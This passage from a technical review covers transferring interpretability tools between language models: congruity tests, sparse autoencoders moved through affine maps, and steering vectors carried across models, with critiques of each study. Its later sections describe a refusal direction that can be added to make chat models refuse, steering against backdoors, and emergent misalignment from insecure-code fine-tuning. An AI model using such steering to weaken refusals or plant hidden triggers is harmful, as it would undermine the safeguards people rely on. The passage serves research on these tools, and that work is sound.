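In this case the features were similar, and so was the circuit, apart from the delay. But this is only one circuit, and Wang and colleagues point out that they compared it only qualitatively, so there is no number for circuit similarity to compare with the one for feature similarity.

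### Comparing interpretations without stating them

Everything described so far required finding and interpreting the circuit in both models, which is the work that transfer is supposed to save. Sun and Toneva propose a test of whether two models share an interpretation that doesn't require specifying the interpretation. They argue that if a small model and a large model pass the test, researchers need to interpret only the small one.

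One difficulty is that a circuit doesn't have a unique interpretation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025), which Sun and Toneva cite, showed that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits. This is partly because descriptions come at different levels of detail. At the coarsest level, a model is a single step from input to output, and any two models with the same outputs share an interpretation. At the finest, the description includes every weight, and no two different models share one. Sun and Toneva prove that if we can choose the level freely for each pair of models, "same interpretation" means only "same outputs". Asking whether two models share an interpretation is therefore interesting only if the level is fixed in advance.

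They therefore call two interpretations equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all the implementations of an interpretation, but one can sample some by altering parts of a model that don't matter for the task. For example, changing the output of a head outside the circuit should not change how the model does the task, so the altered model counts as another implementation. The alterations one allows determine the level of detail.

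The algorithm for two models, A and B, is short:

1. Draw two altered variants of A and two of B.
2. Run all of them on the same task inputs and record their representations.
3. Check whether the first A variant is closer to the other A variant than to a B variant. Do the same with A and B exchanged.
4. Repeat many times. Let $p_A$ be the share of trials in which the A variant was closer to its own kind, and $p_B$ the corresponding share for B.

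The score, which Sun and Toneva call congruity, is

$$1-|p_A+p_B-1| .$$

If representations can't distinguish the two sets of variants, both shares are about one half and the score is 1. If every variant is closer to its own kind, both shares are 1 and the score is 0. The distance in step 3 comes from fitting the best linear map between the two models in each direction and taking the larger of the two errors:

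$$d(H_1,H_2)=\max\Big(\inf_{\|M\|\le 1}\|MH_1-H_2\|,\ \inf_{\|M'\|\le 1}\|H_1-M'H_2\|\Big).$$

Here $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the concatenated representations from all layers, and limiting the size of $M$ and $M'$ prevents a map from stretching any direction.

This improves on a bare similarity score because the spread among variants of the same model provides a standard of comparison. With only a CKA of 0.8, a reader can't judge whether the similarity is high enough.

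However, the formula also returns 1 when $p_A=1$ and $p_B=0$, even though the two sets can then be easy to tell apart. Suppose the A variants all lie close to one point, and each B variant lies one unit from that point in a direction perpendicular to all the others. The A variants are always closer to each other than to the B variants, so $p_A=1$. Any two B variants are $\sqrt2\approx 1.41$ units apart, so each is closer to the A variants than to the other B variants, and $p_B=0$. This could happen with real models if alterations disturb one model much more than the other.

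### Calibration and the result for GPT-2 and Pythia

Sun and Toneva first tried the method on a task where they knew the right answer. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand in RASP, a programming language whose programs compile into transformers. Four sort the list and then check it, for example by testing whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates, one of them by replacing each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and then checking whether any two counts are equal.

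For each solution they trained 100 networks to follow the same internal steps, with 2 to 6 layers, 2 to 8 attention heads per layer, and widths from 32 to 2,048. All 600 networks were at least 96 per cent accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same solution and low between networks with different ones. It also reflected how different the solutions were, averaging 0.43 among sorting solutions but only 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-finding solutions. This experiment is the best evidence for the method, and its results can't simply reflect architecture, since the networks for any one solution varied so much in size and shape.

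Sun and Toneva then applied it to the indirect-object task in GPT-2 and Pythia models with between 85 million and 2.9 billion parameters. They made 10 variants of each model by replacing the outputs of some heads outside the known circuit with those heads' outputs on a prompt in which the two names were swapped. They compared representations on 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between the families, which agrees with the earlier circuit studies. But Pythia-160M was unusually congruent with GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva suggest that similar name-mover heads might explain these exceptions.

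It's hard to know how much this result reflects interpretations, because the models with the same circuit also came from the same family, with the same developer, training data and design. A method that detected only the family would have produced the same pattern. Separating the two explanations would require models from one family that do the task differently, or models from different families that do it the same way.

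Another of their experiments gives some reason to worry about this. They compared GPT-2 predicting the next token in ordinary text with GPT-2 labelling words by part of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens, and higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, where they had expected grammar to matter most. One model doing two quite different tasks therefore scored higher than two model families doing the same task in the same three steps, which scored 0.13. This is what one would expect if the score partly reflects which network is running, though the set-ups differ in detail, so the comparison is only suggestive.

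The high scores within families are also slightly puzzling. The variants of a pretrained model share all of its weights and differ only in the replaced outputs, so they should be closer to each other than to a separately trained model several times the size. If they are, congruity would be near 0 whether or not the circuits matched. Either the replacements change the representations a great deal, or one of the two shares was high and the other low, as in the flawed case above. Reporting $p_A$ and $p_B$ separately would show which explanation is correct.

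### What the theorems bound

Sun and Toneva also prove three results relating representations to interpretations. They measure the distance between two interpretations by the distance between their sets of implementations.

The upper bound on the difference between two interpretations is the sum of the spread of each one's implementations, the distance between the two models' representations, and some error terms. The error terms are small if the models' outputs are nearly the same and if each layer's representation both linearly predicts the output and can be linearly predicted from it. The proof also assumes that a small change to a circuit makes a proportionally small change to its representation, and that the distance between circuits depends only on what one can recover from their representations.

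Similar representations therefore imply similar interpretations only when the spread is small. A detailed interpretation has a small spread because few circuits fit it. A description such as the three steps above fits models that differ in size and in which heads they use and how many, so its spread is probably large. The bound then allows large differences in interpretation even between models with identical representations. The linearity condition is also hard to meet. In an early layer of GPT-2, for example, the choice of name has not yet been computed, so no linear function of that layer's representation at the last position could give the answer.

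The lower bound is meant to establish the converse, that very different representations imply different interpretations. It equals the distance between representations minus the error terms, divided by a number that depends on how sensitive representations are to changes in the circuit. But a lemma in Sun and Toneva's appendix shows that, under the same assumptions, this distance never exceeds the error terms, so the bound is never positive. As stated, the theorem therefore guarantees only that the difference between two interpretations is at least some number that is zero or less, which is true of any two interpretations.

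The last theorem concerns the shares $p_A$ and $p_B$. If two interpretations are far apart, a variant will usually be closer to variants of its own model than to those of the other, unless one model's variants are very scattered or a variant of the other model happens to be nearby. This is a reasonable account of when the method should work and how it could fail. Applying any of the bounds to GPT-2 and Pythia would require estimates of the spread and the error terms in those models. The case for the method currently rests on the experiments.

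### Whether it is enough to interpret the small model

Sun and Toneva conclude from the high congruity within Pythia that the 2.8-billion-parameter model is equivalent to the 160-million-parameter one on this task, and that interpreting the smaller model is therefore enough. They note that Tigges and colleagues found the same interpretation in both models.

The experiment doesn't show that the method would have saved the work. To make the variants, Sun and Toneva needed to know which heads lay outside the circuit, and they took this from circuits that other researchers had already found in every model, including the large ones. Researchers usually find a circuit first and then work out what each part does, so the method might spare them only the second step in the large model.

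Sun and Toneva anticipate this objection. They reply that the method doesn't need a full circuit, only some components that are individually unimportant, and that existing techniques can score every component in a fixed number of runs, whatever the size of the model. This seems right, and it would take much less computation than searching for a minimal circuit, but components that are individually unimportant can be important together. If one head takes over when another fails, removing either has no effect, so both look irrelevant. Tigges and colleagues suspect that this kind of self-repair helps explain why Pythia's performance stays stable while its heads change roles. Even if a check shows that a variant still does the task, the variant might be using its backup heads, and it would then no longer implement the original interpretation at the level of detail that circuit researchers usually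 want. Rerunning the indirect-object experiment with components chosen by these scores would show how much this matters.

Even with a perfect test for equivalence, the interpretation of the small model would leave out things people want to know about the large one. It would not include duplicate-token heads, since Pythia-160M has none in its circuit. It would also not identify which of the large model's heads are name movers, so anyone who wanted to edit or monitor the behaviour would have to search for them. The small model does provide a hypothesis about which types of head to look for and the order in which they act. This makes the search easier, because testing a known list of head types takes less effort than inventing one.

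Sun and Toneva also tested the method on models whose circuits they already knew. A more convincing test would use it to predict whether an interpretation of a small model holds in a large model that nobody has analysed, and then analyse the large model to check the prediction.

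## Sparse autoencoders moved from small models to larger ones

Researchers have to compare circuits part by part, but they can move an SAE between models using only fitted maps, because an SAE consists entirely of directions and offsets. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) transferred SAEs within three pairs of models: Pythia 70M and 160M, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The models in each pair belong to the same family and use the same tokenizer.

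### Maps in both directions

Moving an SAE takes two affine maps, one up from the small model's activation $x$ to the large model's activation $y$, and one down:

$$T_\uparrow(x)=P_\uparrow x+b_\uparrow\approx y,\qquad T_\downarrow(y)=P_\downarrow y+b_\downarrow\approx x .$$

Chen and colleagues train both at once. For each token the loss is a sum of four mean squared errors:

$$\mathrm{MSE}(T_\uparrow(x),y)+\mathrm{MSE}(T_\downarrow(y),x)+\alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}(T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(x)),x)+\alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}(T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(y)),y).$$

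The first two terms penalise bad predictions, and the last two penalise a round trip that doesn't end where it started. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 1 and fitted the maps on 180,000 samples of OpenWebText, a collection of mostly English web pages, leaving out special tokens such as the start-of-text marker.

They also had to decide which layers to connect, so they picked a layer in the small model more or less arbitrarily and connected it to the layer of the large model with the highest SVCCA score. This is a sensible use of a similarity score, because a bad choice only produces a worse map, which can be detected. But a high SVCCA score doesn't show what the large model has that the small one lacks. The score averages correlations over pairs of directions, and there can't be more pairs than the smaller space has dimensions, so the leftover dimensions of the larger space don't lower it.

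To test the maps, they ran the small model up to the chosen layer, mapped its activations into the large model's space, and ran the large model's remaining layers on the result. The table gives the next-token loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct token. For the last column, they mapped the large model's own activations into the small model's space and back before running the remaining layers.

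| Pair | Small model alone | Large model alone | Small model, then large | Large model with a round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.66 |

The stitched GPT-2 model does almost exactly as well as GPT-2 small, which fits Chen and colleagues' view that the weaker model limits performance. They also consider the stitched losses close to the originals, but the stitched Gemma model does worse than either of the models it combines. Its loss is 0.92 higher than the 9B model's, so it typically gives the correct token about 40% as much probability. The published version, *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), describes the representation spaces of small and large models as "highly similar", which seems too strong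 for the Gemma pair.

Both routes reduce the activation to the 2B model's width, but Gemma loses only 0.30 on the round trip, so the narrower width accounts for at most about a third of the 0.92 loss. The rest presumably comes from information that the 2B model hasn't computed by that layer, or that it represents in a form a linear map can't use.

### The algebra of moving an SAE

Let the small model's SAE have encoder weights $w_i$, encoder offsets $b_i$, decoder directions $d_i$ and a decoder offset $d_0$. To apply it to the large model, one maps the activation down, runs the SAE, and maps the reconstruction up. Because both maps are affine, these three steps collapse into one new SAE. Substituting the downward map into the encoder gives

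$$f_i=\sigma\big(w_i\cdot(P_\downarrow y+b_\downarrow)+b_i\big)=\sigma\big((P_\downarrow^{\top}w_i)\cdot y+(w_i\cdot b_\downarrow+b_i)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that keeps most features at zero. Applying the upward map to the reconstruction gives

$$\hat y=P_\uparrow\Big(\sum_i f_i d_i+d_0\Big)+b_\uparrow=\sum_i f_i\,(P_\uparrow d_i)+(P_\uparrow d_0+b_\uparrow).$$

The new encoder weights are therefore $P_\downarrow^{\top}w_i$, the new decoder directions are $P_\uparrow d_i$, and the maps' offsets change only the SAE's offsets. If the original SAE were perfect, the moved one would return $T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(y))$, so it would reconstruct the large model's activations only as well as this round trip does.

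The moved SAEs were much worse than the originals. The Gemma SAE left 0.21 of the variance unexplained in the 2B model, where it was trained, and 0.42 in the 9B model. For Pythia this share rose from 0.17 to 0.52, and for GPT-2 from 0.11 to 0.39. Chen and colleagues also replaced activations with their reconstructions and measured the increase in next-token loss. The original SAE raised GPT-2 small's loss by 0.08, but the moved one raised GPT-2 medium's by 0.96. The moved Gemma SAE raised the loss by 0.85, slightly less than the moved GPT-2 SAE, although it left more variance unexplained.

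They compare each moved SAE with the original in the small model but don't give the same figures for an SAE trained in the large one. Readers therefore can't calculate recovery, the share of a native SAE's effect that the moved SAE reproduces. They do say that the moved SAEs are better than random ones and certainly worse than fully trained native ones.

### The dimensions a moved SAE can't reach

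Chen and colleagues attribute part of this shortfall to the difference in width. Every decoder direction of the moved SAE has the form $P_\uparrow d_i$, so the decoder directions span at most as many dimensions as the small model has. The same is true of the encoder directions. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions and the 9B model has 3,584, so each set of directions leaves out at least 1,280 of the larger model's dimensions, or 36 per cent. For the Pythia pair, with 512 and 768 dimensions, each set leaves out at least a third.

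Consider again a model that tracks both topic and how test-like a text is, and another that tracks only topic. An SAE moved from the second model to the first would give identical features for two texts that differ only in how test-like they are. Fitting the maps on more data doesn't help, because a linear map can't turn one dimension into two.

The round trip loses fairly little, so losing 36 per cent of the dimensions doesn't mean losing 36 per cent of the information. Features that only the large model has are unlikely to fall entirely outside the reachable dimensions, since a randomly chosen direction in the 9B model would on average have 64 per cent of its squared length inside them. But the moved SAE would have no entry for such a feature, because all its entries come from the small model. At best the feature would appear as a mixture of other features, under their labels. The entry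 would be missing even if the two models were equally wide.

A moved SAE can therefore give evidence that the large model shares a feature with the small one, but not that the large model lacks a feature. The wider the large model is relative to the small one, the smaller the share of its dimensions the SAE can reach. If the large model were eight times as wide, the SAE could reach at most an eighth of them.

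*VERS* (2026) describes a similar problem with a different tool. The researchers trained the tool on Qwen3 1.7B, a small language model, to describe an activation in words and rebuild the activation from the description. They then fitted a pair of affine maps and used the tool unchanged on Qwen3 models with 8 and 30 billion parameters. The transfer worked only partly, and the descriptions carried only a small signal specific to the larger model. One would expect this if the tool receives an activation only after it is translated into the small model's space, although an imperfect map could have the same effect.

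### Using the moved SAE as a starting point

An SAE moved from a smaller model can be a good starting point for training even if it performs poorly. Chen and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-160M, some from random weights and some from the SAE they had moved from Pythia-70M. Those that started from the moved SAE needed 30 to 50 per cent less computation to explain around 90 per cent of the variance, including the computation used to fit the maps. Further training also removes the rank limit, because the SAE's directions are no longer confined to the small model's dimensions.

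The method saves computation only for someone who already has the small model's SAE or wants one anyway. By their estimates, a full SAE training run takes $8.2\times10^{16}$ operations on Pythia-70M and $1.2\times10^{17}$ on Pythia-160M, while fitting the maps takes only $1.4\times10^{15}$. Half of the larger run is $6\times10^{16}$ operations, which is less than the full run on the smaller model. The estimates leave out the computation needed to run the language models to collect activations.

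It's unclear how much of the saving would remain at larger scale. Chen and colleagues measured it on the Pythia and GPT-2 pairs but not on Gemma. They also fitted power laws to how reconstruction error falls with training computation. With the transferred starting point, the error begins lower but falls more slowly, with an exponent of 0.14 instead of 0.16 for Pythia and 0.10 instead of 0.15 for GPT-2. If these rough fits are right, the advantage shrinks as training gets longer.

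Chen and colleagues didn't examine whether an SAE that starts from the small model's SAE learns the same features as one that starts at random. Decoder directions rotated less during training when they started from the small model's SAE, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that they began near their final positions. But the SAE may also have kept describing the large model in terms of the small model's features when a randomly initialized SAE would have found others. The training curves aren't enough to tell whether this happened, because two SAEs can explain equal amounts of variance with different features.

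### Probes and steering vectors

The same maps can transfer single directions. Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia-70M for eight yes-or-no classification tasks, then applied them to Pythia-160M activations mapped into the smaller model's space. Probes that read the whole activation were about as accurate as probes trained on Pythia-160M. Probes that read only a few SAE features beat random features on most of the tasks, but did badly on those involving programming and natural languages. Retraining these probes on Pythia-160M made them almost as accurate as native ones, so the transferred features contained the information needed for the tasks.

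For steering, they tried to make Gemma answer English prompts in one of twenty other European languages. None of the 163 prompts asked for a particular language. They subtracted the average activation on English text from the average on, say, German text, and scaled the difference to unit length. They then mapped this vector into the other model and, at each token, set the activation's component along it to its average value on German text. The table gives the percentage of replies in the intended language for some of the languages.

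| Language | 9B, native vector | 9B, vector from 2B | 2B, native vector | 2B, vector from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85 | 83 | 81 | 79 |
| Spanish | 80 | 69 | 74 | 69 |
| Swedish | 79 | 31 | 69 | 48 |
| Greek | 87 | 4 | 85 | 48 |
| Czech | 55 | 0 | 42 | 2 |
| French | 9 | 69 | 83 | 77 |

Averaged over all twenty languages, vectors carried up to the 9B model succeeded 22 per cent of the time and native ones 32 per cent, a recovery of about 70 per cent. But these averages include nine languages for which native vectors succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time. The nine are consecutive when the languages are sorted by two-letter code, from French (fr) to Romanian (ro), which looks more like a fault in one batch of runs than a fact about Gemma. The French vector also hardly worked in the 9B model, where it was native, yet it succeeded 77 per cent of the time after being carried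 down to the 2B model, so its direction must have been roughly right. Over the other eleven languages, the carried vectors averaged 18 per cent and the native ones 54 per cent, a recovery of about a third.

Languages that are more frequent in OpenWebText transferred better. Chen and colleagues fitted the maps on that collection, so a natural explanation is that the fitting data hardly varied along the directions that a Czech or Greek vector uses. If so, the map could fail to transfer Czech even if the two models represent it in compatible ways. Fitting the maps on text in all twenty languages would test this explanation.

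In a second steering experiment, Chen and colleagues tried to make chat versions of Gemma follow instructions about the format of their replies. Vectors carried from the small model to the large one generally had weak effects, and the researchers suggest a similar explanation. The vectors came from the last token of each prompt, where the activations depend on the markers that separate chat turns, and the maps' training data contained no such markers.

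The language experiment also doesn't show that transferring a vector between models saves work. The strength of the intervention was derived from the target model's activations on text in the intended language, and with that text and some English text, one could have built a vector directly in the target model.

### Which features carry over

Chen and colleagues compared individual features by multiplying each feature's activity by its direct contribution to the score of the actual next token. They then correlated this product, over many tokens, between the original feature in the small model and the transferred feature in the large one. A high correlation means that the two features are active in the same places and change the next token's score in the same direction.

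They divided the features into structural and semantic ones by having a language model rewrite each sentence five times, keeping the grammar but replacing the content. "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish." A feature that was active on every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, counted as structural. All the others, such as one for food, counted as semantic. The method is crude, since a feature for the word "But" also counts as structural.

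Structural features mostly transferred well, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or hardly at all. Chen and colleagues suggest that a larger model may use most of its new dimensions for increasingly specific meanings. If so, the features that fail to transfer would often be the ones researchers care about most. But Chen and colleagues also point out that structural features are active more often, so fitting the map by squared error favours them. A rare semantic feature could fail to transfer only because losing it adds little to the total error, as with Czech. Comparing structural and semantic features that are active equally often would help separate the two explanations.

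Chen and colleagues also checked whether a few features keep their function. Two features in GPT-2 small have large decoder vectors that point mostly in directions with almost no direct effect on which token the model predicts. Researchers associate such features with the model's confidence. Both kept these properties in GPT-2 medium. Another feature in GPT-2 small makes a later attention head attend to the start of the text, which effectively switches the head off. When they removed the transferred feature's contribution to one head in GPT-2 medium, that head attended less to the start, as expected. But the same feature had the opposite effect on a different head, which they call somewhat mysterious. Someone relying on the feature's label from the small model would have missed this second role.

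### Whether SAE feature spaces match

Chen and colleagues start from one SAE and move it. One can also train an SAE on each model separately and ask whether the two sets of features have the same arrangement. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, did this in several steps:

1. They paired each feature in one SAE with its most correlated feature in the other, as Wang and colleagues did for Pythia and Mamba.
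2. They discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs with no word in common among their five strongest tokens, and pairs that shared a partner. About 20 per cent usually remained.
3. They compared the decoder directions of the remaining features, using SVCCA and representational similarity analysis (RSA). For RSA, one lists the distances between all the features in each model and correlates the two lists.
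4. They repeated the comparison with randomly shuffled pairs.

SVCCA similarity between layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. RSA was only 0.195, but random pairs scored close to zero. Middle layers matched best in both the Pythia and Gemma model pairs. Groups of features about one subject often matched too. For example, the 24 emotion features in two Pythia models scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs. Country features matched in Pythia, but not significantly between Gemma 1 and Gemma 2.

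These results show that the matched features have a similar arrangement, but the 0.70 describes only the minority of features that passed the filters. Lan and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that parts of the feature spaces are similar. The filters also remove pairs of punctuation features because those pairs lower the score, whereas Chen and colleagues found that structural features carry over most reliably. The two findings are compatible because a feature can be active in the same places and affect the same predictions in two models without having the same position relative to other features. Lan and colleagues mention one case in which paired features had an average activity correlation of about 0.6 but an SVCCA of 0.03.

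The score also depends heavily on the SAEs. When Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same Pythia model from different random seeds, matching layers scored only 0.376 on average, well below the score for two different Gemma models. They attribute this to shorter training, since these SAEs were trained on 100 million tokens and the public ones on 8.2 billion. Whatever the cause, a low score doesn't show that two models differ. They also tried a Pythia model with random weights, where the scores were very low and only 1 per cent of pairs passed the filters. But only 2 to 4 per cent passed for SAEs with the same short training on normal models.

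### Base and chat versions of one model

Transfer should be easiest between a base model and the chat model fine-tuned from it. The chat model starts from the base model's weights and has the same width, so an SAE trained on one can be tried on the other without any map. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, did this with SAEs from a middle layer of three models. In the chat version of Mistral-7B, replacing activations with the base SAE's reconstructions gave almost the same next-token loss as using the chat model's own SAE, though the base SAE had more features active at once. They found much the same in Qwen 1.5 0.5B.

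These results exclude unusually large activations, which make up less than 1 per cent of the total and occur mostly at the start of a text or at line breaks. SAEs trained on the other version of the model reconstruct these activations very badly. Further training on 5 million tokens fixed the problem in Mistral, whereas training a chat SAE from scratch had taken 800 million.

An SAE can also remain usable after pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), a public SAE for Gemma 3 1B left 1.1 per cent of the variance unexplained in the original model, 2.4 per cent after a method called Wanda removed half the weights, and 7.7 per cent after a cruder method that removes the smallest weights.

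In Kissane and colleagues' experiments, the first-generation Gemma 2B was the only model whose SAEs didn't transfer between the base and chat versions. They attribute this to an unusually large difference in weights between the two versions. Lan and colleagues compared the same two versions at one layer and found an SVCCA of 0.84, higher than for the layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B above, with about half of the feature pairs remaining after filtering. A researcher who relied on that score would have expected the SAE to transfer. But the score stays the same when one model's activations are rotated, while an SAE reused without a map stops working. An affine map might have repaired the transfer, but neither group tried one.

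Even a successful transfer doesn't show that the two models have the same features. Kissane and colleagues ask why a chat model refuses harmful requests when its base model doesn't, if their residual streams are so similar. Whatever causes the refusals may account for too little variance to affect the reconstruction much. The base SAE might also already have the relevant features, with the chat model using them differently. Good reconstruction is compatible with both explanations, so telling them apart requires looking at individual features in the chat model.

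## Refusal and other steering directions carried across model families

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that in many chat models, refusal depends largely on one direction in the residual stream, roughly the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones. Adding this direction to a model's activations makes the model refuse ordinary requests too, such as naming three jobs related to computer programming. Refusals are easy to count, so the refusal direction is a convenient test of whether a steering vector found in one model works in another. Researchers have tried transferring it between models from different developers, which is harder than moving an SAE within one family.

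### The claims of 2025

Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, transferred steering vectors between models for refusal and removing backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, point out that the models had at most 3 billion parameters and that Oozeer and colleagues trained each map between models on data from the task itself. The choice of training data matters a great deal, as the later experiments show.

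Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, made a more general claim. If two models share a tokenizer and were trained on the same data, there should be a layer in each and an affine map that takes the source's activations approximately to the target's, for any input of the kind covered by the training data. They also offer an explanation. Suppose there is a universal representation $z$ of each input, and each model keeps a linear projection of it:

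$$x=P_S z+b_S,\qquad y=P_T z+b_T .$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the source and target models' activations. Bello and colleagues recover $z$ from $x$ with the pseudoinverse $P_S^{+}$ and then project it into the target with $P_T$, so the map is $A=P_TP_S^{+}$.

However, they also assume that the universal space has more dimensions than either model. In that case $P_S^{+}P_S$ isn't the identity but a projection $\Pi$ onto the part of $z$ that the source keeps, and the map misses the target's activation by

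$$y-\big(A(x-b_S)+b_T\big)=P_T(I-\Pi)z .$$

This error is the information that the target represents and the source has discarded. It is zero only if the target uses nothing that the source lacks, which is least plausible when the source is the smaller model. The framework therefore explains why some directions, but not all, should carry over from a small model to a large one.

Bello and colleagues carried steering vectors from small models to larger ones in the same family. In one example, they added a vector for dogs from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to a 9-billion-parameter one. The larger model originally continued an unfinished sentence with a remark about a new religion, but with the vector added it wrote about a dog-catcher, fleas and a puppy's first obedience trial. They conclude that affine maps can preserve steering behaviour. Chen and colleagues carried language vectors between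 Gemma models of the same two sizes, and these worked well for German but hardly at all for Czech, so how well steering transfers depends on the direction being transferred.

### The doubts of 2026

A steering vector carried over from a source model can change the target's behaviour without conveying any information from the source, because any large enough change to a model's activations will disrupt its behaviour. To rule this out, one also has to test the effect of adding random vectors of the same size to the target's activations.

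Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, ran this check on four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families. Syed fine-tuned each on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model also behaves badly on unrelated prompts, but Syed measured only how many of 115 replies contained code or code-like text that the prompt hadn't called for. Syed computed a direction for each model, the average activation after fine-tuning minus the average before, and subtracted it while the model generated text. The number of replies with code fell by 21 to 51. Random directions of the same length did almost nothing in three of the four models, and the result for Gemma depended on the random seed.

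Syed then used ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights, to map each direction into the other three models. Six of the 12 mapped directions cut the count by 13 to 46. But in all six cases, a random direction of the same length produced at least half the reduction, which was Syed's criterion for calling an effect non-specific. Most of the effect may therefore have had nothing to do with misalignment.

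Random directions had little effect in the within-model tests on Llama but a large effect in the cross-model ones, which is odd because the target was the same. Syed suggests that the target may be sensitive to perturbations in general. Or the mapped vectors may have been longer than the native ones, which would have made the random vectors matched to them longer too. If so, rescaling the mapped vectors to the native length might restore some specificity. The maps may also have been poor, because Syed fitted them on the same 115 prompts, in spaces with more than a thousand dimensions.

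The direction mapped from Ministral to Qwen distinguished misaligned activations from normal ones with 85 per cent accuracy, but subtracting it changed only one reply in 115. Syed concludes that mapped directions might be good enough to screen models from another family but not to correct them.

Agarwal (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Steering Transfer in Language Models*, tested 20 ordered pairs of models. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, gives the win rates as 71.0 per cent for mapped vectors, 68.0 for the target model's own vectors, 67.3 for a universal condition and 65.7 for the baseline. The mapped vectors' advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). The target model's own vectors beat the baseline by only 2.3 points, so there was hardly any effect to recover, and dividing the mapped vectors' gain by this small gain gives a meaningless recovery of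 230 per cent. Agarwal nonetheless reports that transfer succeeds for most concepts in models above about 1.7 billion parameters and gets worse below that.

Kim and Han (2026) are more optimistic in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*. They map each model's activations into one set of coordinates defined by shared anchor inputs. Behavioural directions from Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi models lined up in this space, and transferred directions raised refusal rates by up to 46 percentage points. But that is the largest shift, so it is weak evidence of how well a typical direction transfers.

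The last doubt concerns the maps themselves. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, paired five teacher models with four smaller or similar-sized student models. For each pair, they fitted a map from the teacher's activations to the student's. On questions that only the teacher had answered correctly, they moved the student's activations toward the teacher's translated activations. This corrected 14 to 50 per cent of these mistakes on TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions) and 8.5 to 43.3 per cent on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems). The TruthfulQA figures, and possibly the GSM8K ones, are for the best of 128 settings in each pair (16 combinations of layers at eight strengths), so a setting chosen in advance would probably correct fewer.

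The maps had an R² of about 0.5 on TruthfulQA and 0.4 on GSM8K. When the researchers applied the TruthfulQA maps to GSM8K, the average R² fell to −3.83, and in the other direction it fell to −1.73. The maps failed to transfer in all 20 pairs, and the researchers took this as strong evidence that the two kinds of reasoning occupy orthogonal subspaces. But a map can fail on new data simply because it was not trained on similar data. Within a domain, a map's overall fit (R²) had almost no correlation (−0.07) with the share of mistakes the intervention corrected.

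A pure rotation fitted to the TruthfulQA activations had an R² of −0.56, worse than a regression on shuffled data. Real pairs of models apparently need maps that stretch some directions more than others, unlike the rotated copies that get a CKA of 1.

### A test on 110 pairs

*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, by a larger group that includes the same three researchers, tries to explain these conflicting results. Armstrong and colleagues used 11 chat models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, which makes 110 ordered pairs. For refusal, they proceeded as follows:

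1. They ran both models on the same unlabelled prompts and recorded the residual stream at the last token, usually halfway through the model, scaled to unit length.
2. They fitted a ridge regression from the source's activations to the target's.
3. They built the refusal direction in the source from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and passed it through the map.
4. They added the result to the target's residual stream and counted how many of 64 new harmless prompts the target refused.

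They define recovery as

$$R=\frac{E_{\text{carried}}-E_0}{E_{\text{native}}-E_0},$$

where $E$ is the refusal rate on harmless prompts and $E_0$ is the rate without steering. If a native direction raises refusals from 2 to 66 per cent and a carried one from 2 to 45 per cent, recovery is 43/64, or 67 per cent. They compared all directions at the target's working strength, the lowest of five strengths at which the native direction makes the model refuse at least half of the harmless prompts.

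The experiment used three controls, all applied at the same strength: a random direction, a random direction perpendicular to the target's native refusal direction, and a random direction from the source model carried through the map. The third is the most informative because it would show whether the map turns every direction into something like the target's refusal direction.

They also transferred two tools that read activations, a correctness direction and a probe that separates positive from negative film reviews. The correctness direction is the average difference, over 50 labelled questions, between the activation on the right answer and on the wrong ones. To answer a multiple-choice question, one picks the candidate whose activation lies furthest along this direction. They tested it on TruthfulQA and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where $E$ is accuracy and $E_0$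 is the accuracy the model gets by choosing the answer it considers most probable. Since both tools are differences between averages, they can be mapped in the same way as a steering vector, whereas *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) transfers probes with the transpose of the reverse map.

The table shows recovery in per cent, except for sentiment, where it shows accuracy. The native sentiment probes averaged 89.5 per cent accuracy, and chance is 50 per cent.

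| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
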